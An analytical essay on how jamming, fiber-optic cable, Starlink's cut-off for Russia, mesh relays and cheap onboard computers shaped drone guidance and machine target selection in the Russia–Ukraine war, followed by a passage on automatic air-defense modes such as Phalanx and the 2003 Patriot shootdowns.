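The sources contradict each other on which side relied more on fiber-optic drones. Palisa also said that Ukraine used 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one, which would mean it flew about 1.7 times as many fiber drones as Russia. But The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), published a month later, describes Ukraine as far less reliant on fiber than Russia.

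Production figures fit Palisa's estimate for Russia fairly well. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production* (2025), the head of a Russian drone maker claimed output of more than 50,000 fiber drones a month. Euromaidan Press puts Russian launches at 10,000 FPV drones a day, or about 300,000 a month. If both numbers are right and output stayed flat, about 17 percent of Russian FPV drones used cable. Any growth in output would bring the share closer to 24 percent. The 60 and 90 percent figures probably describe places where Russia concentrated its fiber drones.

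### When the price of cable rose

In 2026, the cable became far more expensive, which gave armies a reason to look for alternatives. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian soldier, wrote in May that the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from $300 to $2,500, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026). Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* gives a somewhat smaller increase for the fiber itself, from $4–5 per kilometer to $20 and sometimes $30. At those prices, the fiber in a 50-kilometer spool would cost $1,000 to $1,500. The rest of the $2,500 presumably went to winding, the reel and the seller.

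Data centers were buying the same fiber, and both armies depended on China for it. Ukrainian drones had knocked out Russia's only fiber plant in 2025. The plant had made about 4 million kilometers a year, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

On price alone, onboard guidance should have beaten fiber. A radio FPV drone can cost as little as $350, and The Fourth Law's guidance module adds $50 to $100. Putting 20 kilometers of fiber on the same drone adds $400 to $600, not including the cost of winding it, which makes the fiber drone about twice as expensive as the guided one. With a $2,500 spool, it costs six or seven times as much. This comparison overstates the advantage of guidance, because a pilot has to see the target before locking on, and a radio drone may lose its link before then.

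Most buyers kept paying for cable. Ukraine's defense ministry rewrote its contracts so that prices could change with the cost of fiber. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that the army received 374,000 fiber drones through central contracts in 2025 and more than 92 percent as many by late April 2026, about three times the previous year's monthly rate. In November, the Financial Times reported that Russia and Ukraine were competing for Chinese fiber at almost $30 a kilometer, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The newspaper expected drone makers' demand to reach 146 million kilometers by the end of the year, 155 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.

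Zhluktenko wrote that fiber drones had become less common, and The Kyiv Independent reported that the price limited Russian units' ability to use them in large numbers. The best-documented substitute for fiber was another link, Starlink. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Militarnyi that a Starlink terminal cost about 18,000 hryvnias (roughly $420), while the fiber for a 35-kilometer spool cost $700. Roy Gardiner, an analyst at Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that Ukraine had recently put Starlink on more of its attack drones, an option Russia no longer had by then.

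Gardiner also predicted that a cable shortage would speed up work on partial autonomy. That may happen on both sides, but the purchases reported since then have mainly been of more cable.

### What Russian drones used Starlink for

Starlink was never officially sold in Russia, but the Russian army obtained terminals through smugglers and middlemen. In November and December 2025, Russian crews began mounting them on the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made partly of plywood and foam. The Molniya has an average range of 30 kilometers, according to ISW. A satellite link let pilots control it from much farther away, and in January 2026 they hit vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, up to 100 kilometers behind the front. The Rubicon drone center also used Starlink on the BM-35, a faster attack drone whose reported range rose from 200 to 500 kilometers.

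The satellite link let a pilot see the road in real time and steer the drone into a moving truck, which a drone flying to preset coordinates can't do. Russia therefore used remote pilots to hit moving targets deep behind the front, although software that could search for targets was already in development.

SpaceX started restricting Russian use of Starlink on February 1, 2026, at Ukraine's request, according to ISW. The next day, the Ukrainian government decided to allow only registered terminals, and on February 5 its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Russian terminals no longer worked. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the cut-off to February 5.

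### What the block did to drone attacks and the front

The evidence that drone attacks fell comes mostly from Ukrainian officers. The spokesperson of a brigade near Zaporizhzhia said Russian FPV flights and assaults had decreased. On February 17, the spokesperson for Ukraine's southern forces reported fewer FPV strikes but more glide bombs. In January, Rubicon had shown exactly where it struck along the highway, but it gave no detailed locations after February 4. ISW takes this as a sign that the block hurt Rubicon's campaign, though the unit could have had other reasons for secrecy.

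Russia still launched a record 6,583 long-range drones in April, according to AFP's *Russia fired record number of drones at Ukraine in April* (2026). Most of Russia's Geran drones fly to coordinates set before launch, as Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026) explains, so losing Starlink did not affect them. A pro-Kremlin blogger cited by ISW expected rocket launchers on the move to become harder to hit, but not power plants. The lost-link explanation predicts this pattern, because a drone needs someone watching only if the target may have moved.

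*1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) reports that Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, which had not happened since 2023. Russian forces captured 126 square kilometers in February and 160 in March, according to OSW's *Prolonged Russian air strikes against Ukraine* (2026), and 141 in April, according to the Kyiv Independent. That is 4.5, 5.2 and 4.7 square kilometers a day, so Russia did not quickly regain its pace. Because the figures begin in the month of the block, they can't show how much the pace had dropped.

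Conditions also differed along the front. In a later article for CEPA, Kirichenko quotes a mortar commander near Huliaipole who found it "much calmer" after the block. A soldier at Vovchansk noticed no major change and said the Russians there had become "very active with fiber-optic drones". Two soldiers' accounts are weak evidence, but cable would be a good replacement for Starlink close to the front, though useless 100 kilometers behind it.

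The slower advance is hard to attribute to drones alone. Russian infantry had also used Starlink to communicate, and a Ukrainian analyst told Kitachayev that units without it could no longer tell what was happening to their left or right. Ukraine attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region on February 8 and 9, days after the cut-off. Russia was also struggling to find pilots. A Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that it had recruited 16 percent of the students it wanted over four months. Meanwhile, Ukrainian strikes were forcing Russia to move depots and command posts from 60–80 kilometers behind the front to 100 or more.

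### Replacing the link

Russia's first replacement for Starlink, the mesh modem, was already in production when the block began. A mesh modem is a radio that also passes on other radios' signals, so a group of drones can relay video and commands along a chain. UNITED24 Media's *Russia equips Shaheds with Chinese mesh modems, making them FPV-capable* reports that Ukrainian forces began finding Chinese mesh modems on Russia's Shahed-type drones in July 2025, and that Russia was fitting them routinely by September, about five months before the block. On February 1, 2026, the day SpaceX's restrictions began, a group of Shaheds with such modems hit a bus carrying miners and killed at least 12 people.

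Relaying resists jamming because each signal travels a shorter distance. Suppose nine drones are spaced evenly between a pilot and a drone 200 kilometers away. The nearest friendly transmitter is then 20 kilometers from that drone instead of 200. In open air, its signal arrives 100 times stronger, so a jammer needs 100 times the power to drown it out. If one drone is lost, the others can pass the signal around the gap. But relaying requires enough equipped drones in the air at once, which is why ISW doubted that mesh could match the precision Russia had achieved with Starlink.

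Mesh modems help separate the effect of jamming from that of detection because, unlike cable, they resist jamming but still transmit. By February 2026 Russia was using them "everywhere", the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said in Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Russia evidently valued control of these drones more than avoiding detection, since otherwise it would have had little reason to put transmitters on drones that could fly to their coordinates without one.

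By February 9, Russia was sending large numbers of terminals for its Yamal and Express satellites to the front, according to OSW. The satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometers, so a signal takes around 0.24 seconds to go up and back. Sending a picture and getting a command back takes almost half a second, during which a truck at 15 meters per second moves 7 meters. The antennas are also larger and use more power than Starlink's. Such terminals can reconnect a command post but are poorly suited to flying a small drone into a vehicle. Russian units also set up chains of modems and relay stations on the ground, sometimes only 2 kilometers apart.

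Fiber-optic cable filled part of the gap nearer the front. In the Kharkiv region, Russian crews moved from spools of 20 or 30 kilometers in 2025 to 50 kilometers in 2026, according to Gwara Media. In November 2026, Beskrestnov reported that Russia was using more Molniya drones on cable, which can fly up to 30 kilometers at a height of 50 meters. He said in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) that Russia had first tried this a year earlier but had not adopted it widely. Carrying cable reduces the Molniya's range and explosive load, according to an earlier ISW assessment.

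### Did the block produce Russia's AI drones?

Russia was already adding AI to its drones before the Starlink cut-off, so the cut-off can't have started this work. Ukrainians reported AI-equipped Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia in 2026, including some without antennas, but ISW estimates that Russia began fielding modified Gerans with AI components in June 2025, about eight months before the cut-off. ISW also reports that Russian developers had added target acquisition systems to Molniyas by the summer and fall of 2025, before anyone mounted a Starlink terminal on them.

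The Starlink cut-off may have accelerated Russia's adoption of autonomous drones. In February, a Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink, and an analyst guessed three. The Molniya strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia came five months after the block. That timing fits either a rushed response to the block or software that would have been ready by the summer anyway. Monthly counts of AI-equipped Molniyas could settle the matter if they showed a jump after February that other Russian drones did not share.

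The order in which Russia changed the Molniya's controls is more revealing. It tried cable and targeting software in 2025, then put satellite terminals on the drone so that pilots could fly it farther. After losing Starlink, it added mesh modems and used more onboard AI. In November 2026, it returned to cable. If Russia had been trying to remove slow humans from the attack, satellite terminals and cable would both have worked against that aim by keeping a pilot in control. Both make sense if Russia prefers a pilot wherever a connection is available, though it might also have returned to cable because the software performed badly.

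The Gerans show that a drone can have both a link to its pilot and some autonomy. The versions that appeared in June 2025 had AI components, cameras and radio modems. Software can keep such a drone flying while the signal is weak, and a pilot can take over when the video returns.

### A better receiver instead of a smarter weapon

Russia's guided bombs also had to cope with jamming, without a pilot or AI. A kit with wings and a satellite receiver steers each bomb to coordinates chosen before release, so Ukraine can send it off course by jamming the satellite signal. Russia responded by using antennas with several receiving elements. Jamming reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the receiver combines the elements' signals so that noise from the jammer's direction cancels out while the satellite signals remain. In theory, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel noise from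 *n* − 1 directions. Russian bombs used 4-element antennas before March 2024, and newer versions have 8, 12 and 16 elements, which raises the theoretical limit from 3 directions to 15.

Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the result. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty counted bomb craters in satellite images and checked how many lay outside open fields, because most worthwhile targets are presumably not in fields. In part of the Pokrovsk sector in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside fields. Bombs falling at random would have left about 218 there, so the actual number was 1.3 times that. Near Huliaipole from May to July 2026, the number outside fields was roughly 2 to 3.5 times what chance would predict. The journalists credited the improved antennas.

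The two ratios are not quite comparable. Fields covered about 69 percent of the Pokrovsk site, so even if no bomb had landed in a field, the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2. A ratio of 3.5 near Huliaipole means that fields covered more of the land there, which alone raises the ratio for equally accurate bombs. The improvement is probably still real, because at the accuracy seen in 2025, fields would have to cover almost nine-tenths of the site to produce even a ratio of 2. But the researchers didn't know what the bombs were aimed at, and jamming may have been weaker near Huliaipole. Accuracy also fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukraine was adapting its jamming.

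Gerans carry similar antennas, some of them made by the Chinese company Harxon, according to Nordsint. For a bomb or drone aimed at a building, a better antenna is a direct alternative to software that navigates by comparing camera images with maps.

### Where autonomy fits among the alternatives

Because of jamming, both armies needed weapons that could still reach their targets, and they met most of that need with weapons that people still piloted. Autonomy was one of several options, all of which had limits.

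| Answer to jamming | What guides the weapon at the end | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiber-optic cable** | Pilot | Beyond about 50 km, or if the fiber snags or breaks |
| **Mesh radio** | Pilot | If too few equipped drones are in the air |
| **Starlink** | Pilot | If SpaceX blocks the terminal |
| **Anti-jam antenna** | Autopilot flying to fixed coordinates | If the target moves |
| **Terminal guidance** | Software, after a pilot locks on | If the link breaks before the pilot finds a target |
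| **Machine target selection** | Software | If it mistakes one object for another |

The cases are weaker evidence on whether armies rely less on autonomy when a good link becomes available. Both armies were buying more drones of every kind, so spending on guidance software could have grown alongside spending on cable. Other things also changed along with the links, because cable hid the drone and carried its signal behind hills, and Starlink served infantry as well as drone pilots.

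Since February 2026, Russia has had no cheap, dependable way to show a pilot a moving truck 80 kilometers behind the front. Fiber-optic cable is too short, Russia's own satellites are too slow, and mesh networks need a group of drones. Ukraine can still use Starlink at that distance. If losing links leads armies to let machines select targets, Russia should do so sooner than Ukraine for these attacks. Other research predicted the same difference on the grounds that authoritarian governments distrust their own soldiers. As long as only Ukraine has Starlink, a Russian lead in autonomous attack would fit both explanations.

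## What recovered drones and their software show

Investigators who open a crashed drone can check some of what its maker and its enemies have claimed about it. An antenna means the drone could receive or send radio signals. A camera connected to a powerful processor means software could have analyzed the pictures in flight. Stored images of the ground suggest that the drone navigated by sight, and the code may list the kinds of objects developers trained the software to recognize.

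Examining a recovered drone's parts can also disprove claims about its software. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt promoted its large Orion drone as AI-assisted. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists found that recovered Orions lacked the onboard computer that such software usually needs.

Finding such a computer is weaker evidence about a drone's autonomy than finding none, because the computer could run navigation, terminal guidance or target selection. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence reported that a new Russian cruise missile contthe same small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, as several Russian drones. A list of objects in the code is also ambiguous, since a developer might train software to recognize civilian cars so that the drone can attack them or avoid them.

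Wreckage doesn't contain the crew's orders and is a poor guide to how many drones a country has built. Drones that explode leave less to examine, so investigators learn most from duds and downed drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month and that AI versions had appeared "on all fronts". CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. The figures cover different periods and models, and neither gives the share of drones with AI.

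Both sides try to stop investigators from examining recovered drones and their software. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and VGI-9's targeting works only after the crew enters a PIN. Russia's AI Molniya has a circuit meant to blow up the drone when someone opens its top cover, Beskrestnov said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*.

### Terminal guidance in three Ukrainian kits

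Once a pilot has locked onto a target with VGI-9 or The Fourth Law's module, the software searches each new camera frame for the target and steers the drone toward it, with or without a link to the pilot. According to CSIS, VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers an hour, but it cannot reliably hit a chosen point on them.

Software of this kind follows an image without needing to identify what it shows. For example, the ordinary Molniya's guidance tracks a moving object that stands out from its background but doesn't classify it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

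ZIR's software finds possible targets by itself and can operate on its own up to 3 kilometers away. Its developers trained it to detect infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defense systems and armored vehicles. The company was also working on drones that could find and attack targets inside a chosen zone without communication. Replacing a pilot rather than helping one may therefore require new software but few new parts, and investigators could miss the change if the software is encrypted.

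Most published explanations for terminal guidance concern the drone's link to its operator. The Institute for the Study of War writes that Ukraine developed machine vision in response to Russian jamming and because drones were losing their signal before they reached their targets. CSIS calls the Molniya's guidance "a pragmatic response to EW" (electronic warfare).

Speed does appear in The Fourth Law's plans. The company wants software to drop bombs during maneuvers that a pilot couldn't perform in time, and it imagines sentry drones that take off by themselves to meet an incoming FPV drone. For ordinary attacks on ground targets, it wants a drone that only has to be launched and given a point on the map, and that flies there and back in radio silence.

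### Navigating by pictures of the ground

Terminal guidance can't help a long-range drone for most of its flight, because the target isn't in view. Map-matching finds the drone's position by comparing camera images of the ground below with stored satellite images that have known coordinates. The computer searches for the same roads, rivers and fields in both, and the best match gives the position.

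Between matches, the drone estimates its own movement, and small errors add up. A heading error of 1 degree takes it about 175 meters off course over 10 kilometers if no match corrects it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that heavy fighting can make matching unreliable by changing the terrain.

American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used this technique in the 1980s, before satellite navigation was fully in service, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"). The control unit that processes such images on Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the job, and Russia uses one on the Molniya and on newer Gerans. Both armies had a reason to navigate without satellites because of jamming,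 and cheap computers let them do it on cheap drones.

CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometers wide along the border. At 150 kilometers an hour, the crossing takes 24 minutes. The planned route often has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defenses. A pilot's reflexes hardly matter on such a flight. Yet human operators still do most of the steering at the end of an attack by the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful strikes on Russian refineries. Officials would not explain how the drone stays in contact with its operators.

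Ukraine combines map-matching with target recognition for attacks up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Its defense ministry described the method in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map. The onboard computer then takes over, compares the ground with stored images, looks for military equipment, marks a target and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry doesn't say in this description whether a person approves the target.

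The ministry gives two reasons for using AI on these drones: jamming disrupts satellite navigation, and dense air defenses make predictable routes dangerous. It also hopes that automation will raise the "tempo" of attacks, which probably means more strikes rather than quicker reactions by each drone.

### Progress since June 2025

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The software had trouble following moving targets, FPV cameras couldn't recognize anything at 500 meters, and pilots struggled to bring quadcopters within range. Both armies had turned to fiber-optic drones, which were simpler and already resisted jamming. They apparently wanted any working answer to jamming, and fiber-optic cable was ready before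 machine vision.

Terminal guidance then became much more common. By early 2026, according to CSIS, it was standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a drone that originally cost about $300. The Lancet, one of the first Russian drones with machine vision, costs around $50,000.

Machine target selection has progressed less evenly. The Institute for the Study of War's 2025 assessment mentioned a Russian drone, still in testing, that reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. In dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, still called cheap drones that search for their own targets "the next step". He expected Ukraine to need them once Russia learned to stop the mid-range drones Ukraine already had.

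On December 2, 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can also find and select targets, but does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Russia had recently been sending dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, although these drones are more effective at night. Analysts suspect it was training and calibrating its autonomous systems.

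### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, about six Molniya drones flew toward the city of Zaporizhzhia. None was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. One headed for a gas station, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

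Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May, and investigators had already found Molniyas with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how investigators explained the July attack. Air-defense commanders suspected that no pilot was involved because of the missing antennas and the Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The module was not encrypted, so investigators could see the images of terrain that would have kept the drone on course. They also said its code showed which objects the software was looking for, including propane tanks.

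They concluded that people had chosen the gas station before launch and that the software chose the exact point to hit, most likely the tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

The reporters confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them debris from two AI-guided Molniyas, and they photographed the computer modules inside. Nvidia identified the modules from the photographs as Jetson Orins. It does not sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them widely. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The descriptions of the code, the stored images and the radio silence all come from Ukrainian officials and investigators, who have an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons.

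We can't tell from the flight what the software had chosen, because the drone never reached the tanks. A drone flying to a fixed point without recognizing anything could have hit the same wall. The case that the software selected a target therefore depends mainly on the code. Still, the account is plausible, since Russia had spent more than a year testing another drone with similar equipment. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said the attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

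It is unclear why Russia chose gas stations and military recruitment centers for these tests. Perhaps fixed targets make results easier to judge, because the testers know where the drone should have gone.

### A drone with nothing to hear

One reason to leave out a drone's radio is to avoid jamming, and another is to evade radio detectors. Beskrestnov says the AI Molniya is also hard to detect by radar or by its heat, so it can get very close before anyone notices it.

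Ukraine has since shot down one of these drones over Zaporizhzhia with interceptor drones made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry. The company's interceptors had accounted for 43 percent of the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press.

The missing parts hint at which motive mattered. According to Beskrestnov, the AI Molniya has no satellite navigation either. A satellite receiver only receives signals, so removing it doesn't help hide the drone from radio detectors. The builders more likely left it out because Ukraine jams satellite signals, or to save money.

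Pilot safety is a related motive for autonomy. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025), Fedorov cited Rubicon's hunt for drone operators. But his first aim was for operators to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow later. The longer control link would protect pilots, who would still make the decisions.

A pilot controls Ukraine's Hornet drone over a signal that is hard to detect. The drone costs $6,000, has a range of more than 100 kilometers, and is made by Perennial Autonomy, the American company that developed the Bumblebee under its former name, Swift Beat. Photographs by Russians who examined a downed Hornet show antennas in its wings. According to Modern Ghana, a Russian military blogger reported that the control signal blends in with civilian Wi-Fi traffic, which Russian jammers don't target. Other Russian bloggers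 admitted that their army's detectors didn't cover the Hornet's frequencies. The Hornet may therefore avoid both jamming and detection while keeping its link to the pilot, at least until Russia adjusts its equipment.

### How the Russian and Ukrainian drones differ

Early versions of Russia's V2U drone had a communications link that later ones lacked. Ukrainian forces had noticed the drone by May 2025, when Beskrestnov reported 30 to 50 flights a day. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, Ukrainian intelligence took one apart and found a single satellite navigation module and a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card. Calibre Defence reports that a pilot could use the mobile connection to fly the V2U by video. CSIS found that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

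Russia removed the mobile modem months before the Starlink cut-off, and CSIS points out that this left electronic warfare with no control signal to disrupt. But a phone company can also cut a mobile connection by blocking the SIM card, so jamming may not have been the only concern. The recovered drones show that the builders removed the modem, but their reason has to be inferred.

The modem also makes the most alarming report about the V2U harder to interpret. On May 24, 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones had circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in its market. CSIS cites what appears to be the same attack as evidence that the drones selected targets and coordinated without a pilot. Yet V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a pilot may have guided at least one of the seven. CSIS also suggests that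 the drones recognize each other by painted wing markings, but calls this an inference that nobody can confirm.

Accounts of the Hornet are similarly incomplete. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can pick out a Russian truck without a connection to its pilot, but that the AI's precise role is unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment. The drone destroys itself on impact, so the attack videos from its camera must have been sent back over a link. The broadcaster France 24 examined 13 such videos, nine of which showed strikes more than 80 kilometers behind the front. Someone could have been watching in those attacks when the drone marked its target. If a drone lost its link before the strike, there would be no video of the strike to publish.

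Ukraine has also tested drones that no pilot could have controlled. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) reports Fedorov's account of a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

An earlier test may have killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode" that let them attack without human control. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. A later inspection with piloted drones indicated that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator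 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The evidence is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, because it comes from a drone maker and includes no published wreckage or code. If the account is right, Ukraine used machine target selection against people two years before the gas station attack, in a place that piloted drones could also reach, at least afterward.

| Drone | Link | Who or what selects the target | Main evidence |
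|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Molniya** | Usually radio | Pilot | CSIS's study of Russian drones |
| **AI Molniya** | None found | Software, at a place set before launch | Wreckage and code described by Ukrainian officials |
| **V2U, mid-2025** | Mobile network | Software or a pilot | Recovered drones |
| **V2U, late 2025** | None found | Software | Recovered drones |
| **Hornet** | Radio | Unclear; software may be able to | Russian examination, videos, Barros |
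| **Bumblebee** | Works with or without a pilot | Software can | Ukrainian brigade's account |
| **Drone tested in Crimea** | None | Software | Fedorov's statement |

### Why software came to choose targets

The clearest cases of machine target selection are drones with no link to an operator. That fits the lost-link argument, but the argument holds only when it is uncertain where the target will be, since a drone sent to fixed coordinates doesn't need to select a target.

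Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN reach nearly the same conclusion about Russia. They argue that without Starlink or a relay network, Russia can attack only rear targets whose coordinates it already knows, but that autonomous drones could also hunt moving targets in a chosen area. They see this as the reason Russia is developing such weapons.

According to CSIS, target recognition works at about 1 kilometer on average in combat. A truck spotted 80 kilometers away could drive 32 kilometers during the drone's 48-minute flight, so the drone would have to search a long stretch of road and might pass several other trucks. A working link would let a pilot do the searching, but faster reactions would not solve the problem.

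The Zaporizhzhia attack doesn't fit this pattern well, because gas stations and propane tanks don't move. Recognizing the tanks might have corrected a small navigation error at the end of the flight. But the operators could have marked the tanks in advance on a stored image, so they had little need to let the software choose. The attack makes more sense as practice for moving targets. According to Ukrainian assessments, the AI Molniyas were flown by Russia's 50th Varyag brigade and Rubicon, two units that try out new drones.

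An army also has to accept the software's mistakes. Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25 percent error rate would hardly matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. But sending more drones raises both the chance of hitting the target and the chance of hitting something else. If four drones each have an independent 25 percent chance of choosing the wrong object, the chance that at least one chooses correctly is over 99 percent, and the chance that at least one chooses wrongly is 68 percent.

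Reaction time explains little about the recovered drones. A Russian blogger said that soldiers under attack by the Hornet usually "don't have time to react", but that is because the drone approaches quietly. However, Fedorov expects autonomous drones to fight each other eventually, and human reactions could matter a great deal in such combat.

Software that selects targets while a pilot is still connected would be better evidence for the speed explanation, though its purpose could also be to save labor. The V2U drone of mid-2025 is the closest example, since it had a modem and reportedly needed no approval to strike. Nobody has established whether a pilot was connected when the drone chose a target, and its builders had removed the modem by that autumn.

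## Air defense, where reaction time matters most

A ship's crew controls its guns over cables inside the hull, so jamming can't cut the crew off from them. Yet navies gave some of these guns an automatic firing mode decades before the war in Ukraine. Jamming can't explain that decision, so air defense is the best place to look for weapons that militaries automated because people react too slowly.

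### Weapons that have long fired by themselves

The American Phalanx, a six-ton ship's gun with its own radar and a 20-millimeter cannon, entered production in 1978. It could already detect, evaluate, track and engage targets automatically, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret*, and hundreds of ships now carry it. Suppose a missile flies 5 meters above the sea at 300 meters per second toward a ship whose radar is 15 meters above the water. The radar can first detect the missile about 25 kilometers away, 84 seconds before impact. But the gun is a last resort. If it can hit the missile only in the final 1.5 kilometers, it has 5 seconds to do so, and an approval that took 10 seconds from that point would come after the impact.

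Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, reaches much farther and usually gives the crew more time. Officers can set rules in advance, based on a target's speed, height and course, and decide whether the system may fire on those rules alone.

Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, defend armored vehicles by detecting an incoming rocket and firing at it. A rocket-propelled grenade launched from 100 meters away at 300 meters per second arrives in a third of a second. That is about half the time a driver takes to react, so nobody could approve the defensive shot before the grenade hit.

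Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, fires only with an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly.

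| System | Time available | What people set beforehand | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx** | About 5 seconds within gun range | Whether automatic mode is on | The firing, if they notice an error at once |
| **Aegis** | About 84 seconds against the missile above; minutes against a high-flying aircraft | The rules for firing and whether approval is needed | The launch |
| **Active protection** | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | Whether the system is on | Practically nothing against a close shot |
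| **Patriot** | About a minute in one 2003 case | The mode and whether launchers are ready | The launch, and the missile in flight |

The need for speed almost fully explains why Phalanx and active protection systems have automatic modes. Patriot's automatic mode has a more complicated history. It came from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a target. Hawley says the Army included the mode in Patriot partly because it was available. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the mode because lower airspace contained many things the software could misidentify. The Army changed its practice after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

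People can also make fatal mistakes when they decide whether to fire. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The captain approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the case to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to such accidents.

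### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery fired in self-defense. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had also failed.

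The Tornado case does not fit the speed argument well because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry, the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

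After that incident, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target again before anything was fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile where the software had sent the interceptor, but its seeker detected the F-18.

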